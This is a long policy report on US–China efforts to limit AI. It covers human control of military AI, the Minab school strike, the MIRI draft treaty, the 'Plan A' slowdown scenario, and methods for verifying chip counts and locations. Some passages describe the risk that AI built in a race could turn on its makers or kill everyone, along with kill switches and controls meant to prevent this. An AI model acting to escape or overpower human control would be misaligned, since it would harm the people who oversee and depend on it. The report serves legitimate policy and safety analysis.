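The promise is probably easy to keep. Neither leader wants a machine that can start a nuclear war on his behalf, and a launch involves so few decisions that a person can make them all. In terms of the worked example of the race, each country does better by holding back here, whatever the other does. The statement therefore did little to change either country's plans, but was useful for reassuring each side about the other.

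### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Ordinary military operations are a harder subject, because they involve thousands of decisions and speed can win battles. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that competition over AI would not affect the understanding.

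No Chinese text confirming this had come to light by early December. Xi's remark about human control in Xinhua's English account is compatible with what Bessent described but does not mention armed forces. Xinhua's longer Korean account does not mention military decisions either. The leaders may have agreed on something that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment. As treasury secretary, Bessent also does not command anyone who would have to carry it out. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

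Bessent described the understanding in three ways in the same interview, and they differ a good deal:

- Humans should be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in *major* military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military *operation* without a human being involved.

A requirement to keep humans in military decisions could mean anything from having a person take part each time software picks a target to having a president order the war, after which software could choose every target.

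"Major" also needs a definition, which could be based on the number of people an attack is likely to kill, the weapon or the target. A definition based on deaths would miss some of the most dangerous acts. Blinding an early-warning satellite, for example, may kill nobody but could convince a government that a nuclear attack is about to begin. A list of sensitive targets, including nuclear forces, command centres and warning systems, would cover such acts better, although each side would have to reveal which of its systems it most fears losing.

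### What "involved" asks of a person

Military planners distinguish between a human "in the loop", who has to approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. Human involvement can also mean an officer who only sets the rules beforehand and reads a report afterward.

Even human approval can be a weak safeguard. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and no good way to discover that the computer was wrong.

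The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon, raises the same problem on a much larger scale. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the American unit best placed to hit each target and proposed weapons and directions of attack, according to a speech by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, summarised in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the technology had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under a hundred a day to a thousand, and to as many as five thousand with language models, according to techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson*.

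American forces hit about a thousand targets on the first day. One officer approving all of them over 24 hours would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten officers on duty at all times would have had about 14 minutes per target, or about three minutes if there had been five thousand targets a day. These figures are only illustrative, since planners had surely prepared many of the targets beforehand. But even a process that is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes in a thousand that someone has to catch.

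### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Reports put the number of dead at between 150 and about 180, most of them children.

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault, probably because it used outdated information about the target, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March. The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016. The school was listed online, and satellite pictures showed its playground. American forces also overlooked a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which describes flaws in the military's target databases.

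AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, people familiar with the strike blamed humans in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's report, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the officials did. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

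The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing what it knows. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed people who took part in the strike, but it delayed an intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

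Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said his forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets but insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. If they did, the attack would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding.

More time alone might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones. A person can correct a system only if they have evidence the system has not already filtered, enough time to examine it, and the authority to say no. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against public maps, which would alert a reviewer when a supposed barracks appears online as a school. A useful definition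 of "involved" would therefore specify what the person must check and exclude anyone who signs without checking it.

### What is known about China's military AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have planned since at least 2019 for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI in intelligence, command and weapons. Chinese researchers publish a good deal about it. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science described adapting Meta's open-weight Llama model to analyse military intelligence. In 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines.

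The PLA's papers and parades are better evidence of what it wants than of what it can do. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no wartime record comparable to Maven's in Iran. Outsiders don't know how many targets its systems could propose in a day or how carefully anyone would check them. How far the PLA would trust machines is also hard to predict. The Communist Party keeps tight control over its officers and may be just as unwilling to delegate to software. But it has complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions, and a leader who believes that might prefer a computer's advice to theirs.

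China's public position sounds restrictive but would still allow many autonomous weapons. In talks at the United Nations, China has supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would not cover an armed drone with an off switch. American policy is also permissive. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. An understanding that humans should be "involved" may suit both governments because neither would have to change its plans.

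### Why a pledge about software is hard to verify

A rule that drones must wait for human permission to fire would be hard to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software settings. The drone has the same airframe, sensors and warhead either way, and its operators could remove the need for permission with a software update or a switch built in from the start. Inspecting the code would therefore reveal little about how the drone would behave even a day later. Neither government would allow such an inspection anyway, because the code would also reveal how to jam or deceive the weapon. Counting AI chips might help to check limits on training large models, but it does not help here because a drone needs only a small model.

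Militaries would be most tempted to drop the requirement for human approval during a war. Each side would jam the other's radio links, and a drone that needs approval can't attack once it loses contact with its operator. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to build weapons that can finish an attack on their own.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep people involved. One Ukrainian in the drone business told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Pentagon figures published in 2024 had Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Those figures are old, and the gap has probably narrowed. As it closes, keeping a person in the loop will slow decisions more and improve accuracy less, so a promise to do so may become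 harder to keep than it is now.

### What the governments could do without inspections

The easiest step is to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, in both languages, and have the defence ministries adopt it. Each side could then publish the doctrine that follows from it, stating which decisions need a person, what rank that person must hold, and what they must check. Because officers train by doctrine, a government that published a false one would have to train thousands of people in the real one secretly, and some of them might talk.

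The next step would be to set definitions, starting with a short list of actions that software should never take alone. Attacks on nuclear forces and their warning systems are the obvious candidates, because a mistake there could do the most harm. The list could grow later.

Officers could test the definitions in a joint tabletop exercise, such as one in which an uncrewed Chinese boat rams an American destroyer and Beijing does not yet know why. In 2014 the two countries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but they wrote them with crews in mind. They could add rules for drones, such as a minimum distance from crewed ships. Both sides could partly verify compliance by checking on radar whether drones keep that distance.

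Advance notice of weapons tests could prevent some false alarms. China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Before a large trial of autonomous weapons near the other's forces, each government could likewise announce the area and dates without explaining how the weapons work. Such a rule would fit in the military crisis memorandum that the two sides promised in September 2026.

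These steps would make accidents and misunderstandings less likely between governments that want to avoid them, but none would stop a government that had decided to hand its targeting over to software.

### Whether unverified pledges are worth having

Sceptics can point to Shenzhen, where on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Reuters, 2026). According to the same report, Putin himself said that the declaration would not force countries to comply. Russia had signed the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. On this view, leaders make such pledges because they require no sacrifice and earn friendly headlines, and then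 go on buying the same weapons. A pledge may even do harm if the other side relaxes.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. The statement gave officials in both countries a position to work from, though it did not cause the treaty, which relied on detailed inspections. A president's pledge to keep the human approval step can also strengthen the case of an American military lawyer or a Chinese engineer who objects to removing it.

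The closest precedent between the two countries is Xi's 2015 promise to Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies for a year or two, though the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The promise seems to have had some effect for a while, but it had two advantages that a pledge about targeting software lacks: it was backed by the threat of sanctions, and victims could discover a break-in.

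The nuclear statement deserves more trust than the Shenzhen understanding because it is narrow enough that both governments know what would violate it, and each has strong reasons of its own to comply. The Shenzhen understanding is so loose that a government could hardly break it, so compliance would reassure nobody. Beijing could improve it considerably by confirming a text, and Washington could do so by releasing the Minab findings, which would show what US officers do when they approve a target.

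## Proposals for binding limits on AI development

As of early December 2026, no agreement between Washington and Beijing limits how capable an AI model anyone may build. Two groups of American researchers have described in detail what such a limit might look like. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the two countries slow AI development without stopping it.

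### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council could later admit some of them as members. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing claims it as its own. Under the proposal, Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

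The main limit is on training, which the draft measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), training a model is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody needs permission.
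- Further training of models that predate the treaty may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

The top limit is low: training DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when MIRI was writing, took about three times as much computation. The draft lets people keep sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) without supervision, because that many would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger would cross the top limit in about three and a half hours, so inspectors would have to be at large data centres all the time.

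The draft treaty also restricts research, because a limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

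Members would first respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, a member could hack the offending project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacking member would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. Even after it left, others could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

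The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of aligning AI with its developers' goals and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse.

Under the MIRI draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's approval. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, and each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other's violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI borrowed the idea of surprise inspections, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it.

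### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the politics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. After several alarming incidents in the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint rules to China. Beijing accepts because it has similar fears and, as the country behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

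Under one proposal, each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and can see what the other's companies do in the data centres where they train models. Companies must publish their training methods, but their customers' conversations stay private. The two governments set a common ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause it at the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of AIs at that level for alignment research in guarded data centres. If that research fails, the pause continues past 2040.

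Plan A's most unusual feature is its provision for the agreement's collapse. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so a race that restarted years later might have ten or a hundred times as much compute and go much faster. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports two remedies that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo described in an interview. Each country could hold a kill switch for the data centres that the other builds after the deal. Or each could build its new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

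| | MIRI draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | Slow it down until about 2040 |
| Who decides | A US–China council, by consensus | National regulators, then bargaining between governments |
| Main limit | Fixed amounts of training compute | A common ceiling on capability, which rises |
| Research on general AI | Banned or supervised | Published, with regulators slowing it down |
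| Open weights | Old models stay in use; new ones face the same limits as closed ones | No further advanced ones |
| Response to a breakdown | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Each side can destroy the computers the other has built since the deal |

### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also give governments new powers that they could abuse. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and they think superintelligence controlled by one company or government would threaten freedom more than the treaty would. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

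Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by 2036–37. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites another of the project's estimates, a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

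Critics also object that the plan threatens privacy. Governments would get physical access to nearly everything people do with AI so that they could check how companies use their chips, and the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses doubt that they would honour promises not to look. The plan reserves the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for consumer services that are guaranteed to keep no records. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with a much larger private share and without the ban on open weights.

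### What made arms control hold

Arms limits have worked best when inspectors could count the weapons covered. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of warships, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of them. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in 1963, except for underground ones, which were too hard to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built a vast secret weapons programme after joining it.

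AI partly meets this condition. A few factories make nearly all the best chips, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Algorithms are much easier to hide, because a handful of people with ordinary computers could make a breakthrough in training. That part of the problem looks more like controlling biology than controlling missiles.

Countries also find it easier to give up weapons they don't much need. The powers that renounced poison gas in the 1990s mostly had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and their generals had never thought gas very reliable. AI would be much harder to give up, because both governments want frontier models for their economies as well as their armed forces. But Kokotajlo thinks AI built in a race would more likely than not turn on its makers, whereas a nuclear bomb is very unlikely to go off in its owner's hands. He also thinks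 a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator. If he is right, each country has a selfish reason to stop that it never had with nuclear weapons, though this will only persuade leaders who believe him.

The slow pace of arms control negotiations is another problem. START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, whereas the gap between the best Chinese and American models changes within months. A FLOP limit that looked strict when talks began could be far too loose by the time the two countries signed.

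Many treaties ended because of politics that had little to do with the weapons. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. North Korea quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Still, that treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states small, which most people count as a success. MIRI can't accept partial success, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as bad as a nuclear war. Plan A assumes that the agreement will probably fail one day, and aims to finish the alignment work before then.

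### Whether a country would stay in the deal

Dave Friedman thinks Plan A starts in the wrong place. He argues that two countries can share a fear of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites and who profits afterwards. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken a rule, but it gives that country no reason to keep obeying when its technology, leaders or relative power change. Much of this argument would also apply to MIRI's draft.

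The kill switches are meant to deter countries from leaving the agreement to race, since a country that left would lose its newest computers. Friedman replies that such exposed computers could make a crisis worse. Unlike nuclear missiles on submarines, data centres in Mongolia can't survive a first strike, and a government that expected to lose them might strike first or act on a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

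 Engineering alone can't fix this weakness, because a switch that makes cheating costly also gives each government a hold over the other's economy.

The essay mainly criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. The essay asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of Plan A's authors replied that muddling through with full information would still be better than the present, and invited critics to suggest something better.

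MIRI's draft keeps existing limits in force unless the council agrees to change them, so a deadlock leaves AI development restricted. But the same rule lets either the United States or China block a finding that it has cheated.

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one critic suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another. One author thought that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

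### Whether the United States would give up its lead

Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up. Friedman points out that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a large American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. MIRI's proposed halt partly shares this problem, since it would leave the United States with about seven times as much compute as China.

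MIRI responds that the US lead is worth little. MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The publicly visible gap was even shorter in late 2026. If nobody can control the AI being built, losing a few months' lead matters little, but someone who thinks American companies can control it will judge the trade-off differently.

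China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries in which China already leads, from batteries to industrial robots, and doubts that a country this confident would accept intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind in AI. The author who replied conceded the point, but added that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. He expects that, in general, the side that is falling behind will want a deal more than the other side does.

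That appears to contradict Roussel and colleagues, in whose model the state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. But each state in their model chooses for itself. The weaker side might prefer a binding deal that guaranteed it a tie over the chance to overtake a rival that had paused.

### Whether the benefits can wait

A slowdown would delay cheaper goods, and people would die of diseases that faster AI development might have cured in time. MIRI replies that existing models would stay in use and that specialised AI for medicine or driving could still improve. Kokotajlo argues that even AI frozen at its present level would, over about 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did.

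Plan A describes a scenario in which the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and governments have to cap growth at one doubling a year. Alexander therefore thinks people who want fast progress should like the plan, but that argument depends on accepting the forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a slowdown would delay useful inventions for no reason. Markets might also fall sharply as soon as governments announced a pause, long before any gains appeared.

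### Whether better algorithms would defeat the limits

The two plans differ most on research. MIRI wants to stop research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. Plan A requires companies to publish it, so that outsiders can spot dangers and no company can hide an advantage. This requirement also gives companies less reason to pay for such research.

Critics in the AI Futures Project's discussion think publication would speed up research. They cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google's researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI and Anthropic then built on. Another participant says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing research. A sceptic doubts they could. He imagines an Indian company making a small, poorly documented improvement that rivals copy within weeks, while an American agency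 with 200 staff is busy with complaints about other matters, such as bias. He expects such regulators to slow progress by a factor of two at most.

MIRI's ban would do more, if governments could enforce it. MIRI thinks they could, because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and most researchers obey the law. The ban would greatly restrict what scientists may study and say, and one Plan A co-author fears this would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

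MIRI's draft was also written for the AI models of August 2025. It leaves people free to run existing models because those did not seem able to speed up AI research much. The draft warns that once models can do so, a treaty would have to police what people use them for, which is far more intrusive. A treaty that started from the models of December 2026 might already need such controls.

### Smaller agreements

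Friedman prefers to begin with narrow duties that either side can reverse. He suggests shared tests for a few potentially catastrophic AI capabilities, limited visits to civilian data centres, and some relief from export controls, depending on China's conduct. As early steps, MIRI proposes that the two governments promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks, warn each other before very large training runs, and agree on how to test open-weight models for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. A contributor to China-US Focus suggests that they also exchange information about accidents and misuse, with the aim of keeping competition under control rather than ending it.

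Joint conditions for releasing open weights look like the most practical of these proposals. Moonshot already says it does not want its weights to push hacking ability beyond its current limits. The two governments could turn that into a shared rule against publishing any model that scores above an agreed threshold on tests of cyber and biological skills. Anyone can download published weights and run the tests, so neither side would have to inspect the other. But they would discover a violation only after the model had spread, and the rule would restrict China more because its best models are open. Washington would have to offer something comparable, such as requiring American companies to check who uses closed models above the same threshold.

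Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He suggests, among other things, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. He expects this to slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. The effect on China would depend on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which is disputed.

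### Who supports limits

Trump objects to both global and bilateral limits on AI. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control it, as reported in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Four days later, just after Xi's visit to Washington, he compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming. He also ruled out working with China on the technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

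Some of the people Trump says he is protecting, including leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have backed a coordinated slowdown, which his allies dismiss as alarmist or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also want to prohibit superintelligence, but they oppose a ban on new American data centres because they think it would weaken the country while others carried on.

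In China, support is visible mainly among scientists. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Chinese researchers helped write the Beijing red lines of 2024. Xi wants AI under human control but has not proposed a limit on what anyone may build. Plan A predicts that the Communist Party will change its mind once it understands the stakes. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders may already understand them and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

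AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* describes Trump's taste for deals with individual leaders as an opening, and the incident channel lends that view some support. A limit on development would require far more of him than the channel does. But Plan A depends on a decision that comes in 2028 or 2029, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so another president may have to make it.

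## How compliance could be checked

Neither government is likely to accept a limit on AI development unless it can check that the other is complying. Most proposals for such checks focus on chips, which are much harder to hide than algorithms. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations paper by scientific advisers, says that compute is also easy to measure and that inspectors could establish, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much goes into training.

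An inspector needs to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, who uses them and what for. A mistake about any one of these can defeat the inspection, even if the other answers are right. If China declared nine data centres out of ten, inspectors could monitor those nine perfectly and still miss an important training run at the tenth. The same problem applies to the United States, which has about seven times as much compute to track.

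### How many chips exist

New chips are the easiest to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these sites could record each chip as it leaves the production line and track it until it is installed in a data centre. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, though that could change if simpler chips became good enough.

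China's own chipmakers make compliance harder to check. American inspectors would need access to the plants that produce Huawei's chips, and Beijing sees those plants as its way to escape American export controls. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the chip supply is easy to control because all the important factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would want something in return for cooperating.

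Chips that already exist are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further research would probably account for most of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of all the chips to particular sites, though it looked only for the largest sites.

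Smuggling would make China's opening declaration hard to believe. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could be off by more than a factor of two in either direction. If Beijing declared 300,000, Washington could not tell whether that was all of them or only half. Trade records help a little. Epoch AI found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers, for example, but such records show only that chips moved, not where they ended up.

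The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and estimates, according to Alexander, that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimated in his interview with Rodriguez that about 99% of the relevant compute was in large data centres that their owners could declare. These figures may be compatible with Epoch AI's, because Plan A assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by 2029. The compute smuggled into China by 2025 would be about a third of 1% of that total, though smuggling will presumably continue after 2025 and raise the share.

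### Where the chips are

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) grade ten methods that Washington could introduce within about a year to check whether exported chips have stayed with approved buyers. They think the same methods could also help to monitor an international agreement. The table gives most of their grades, which are based on their own judgement rather than test results.

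| Method | In use already? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export records | Partly | Low | Low | Forged papers, chips that resellers sell on |
| Visiting the site | Yes | High | High | Dummy servers, undeclared sites |
| Inspecting by video | Partly | Medium | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Recalling random chips | No | High | Medium | Swapped serial numbers, unregistered chips |
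| Timing a signal | No | High | Low | Chips in transit or switched off |
| Checking buyers | Yes | Medium | Low | Well-hidden owners |
| Comparing stated use with the buyer's business | Partly | Low | Low | Front companies with a plausible business |
| Auditing cloud providers | No | Medium | Medium | Work split among several providers |

The high grade for visits may be too generous. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set out non-working replicas of servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines run. A working chip can also identify itself with a built-in secret key. According to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, several kinds of chip can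 already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

Monitoring a site with cameras costs less than sending inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-proof housings, and UN inspectors in Iraq once installed cameras at missile test stands. AI can now generate fake video in real time, so an inspector watching remotely would have to ask people at the site to do something they couldn't have prepared for, such as holding up a code the inspector has just made up. Placing each camera in view of another also makes tampering harder.

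Inspectors can also require owners to send chips in for inspection. Under one of Avellar and Grunewald's schemes, the owner of a randomly chosen chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had secretly sold the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. Honest owners would face little disruption, because data centres already have routines for replacing chips that fail. In one American research centre, about 0.45% of comparable chips needed replacing each year.

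#### Timing a signal

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a message from a server in Singapore needs at least 12.7 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai, and the reply needs at least as long to return. If the reply arrives in less than about 25 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai.

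Suppose a chip that should be near Kuala Lumpur responds to the Singapore server in 8 milliseconds. The signal cannot have travelled more than 2,400 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China.

A slow answer proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in empty space, cables take detours, and an owner can add delay on purpose. A chip that answers in 40 milliseconds might be in Shanghai, or in Malaysia on a bad connection. Inspectors could accept a fast answer as good evidence and look further when an answer is slow. They would also have to calculate the maximum distance from the speed of light, because if they assumed ordinary internet speeds, an owner with a direct private cable could make a distant chip look close.

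A timing-based location check fails if someone takes over the server that does the timing, or extracts the chip's key, which would let another computer answer in the chip's place. Engineers have made a simple version work on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. Avellar and Grunewald cite costs of under $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

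#### Checking a sample

Inspectors can detect secretly moved chips by checking a random sample rather than every chip. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them. Each chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance that 300 such chips are all in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the same share is missing, 300 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for one million. If inspectors draw a new sample every quarter, the country's chance of avoiding detection for a whole year is about one in 170,000.

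Small diversions are harder to catch. If the country has moved only 0.1% of its chips, inspectors making 300 checks will find a gap 26% of the time, and they need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. They will also find gaps with innocent causes. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year and the register is a month out of date, about one in ten samples of 300 will include a chip that is missing only because it broke. Inspectors would need to hear the owner's explanation before anyone made an accusation.

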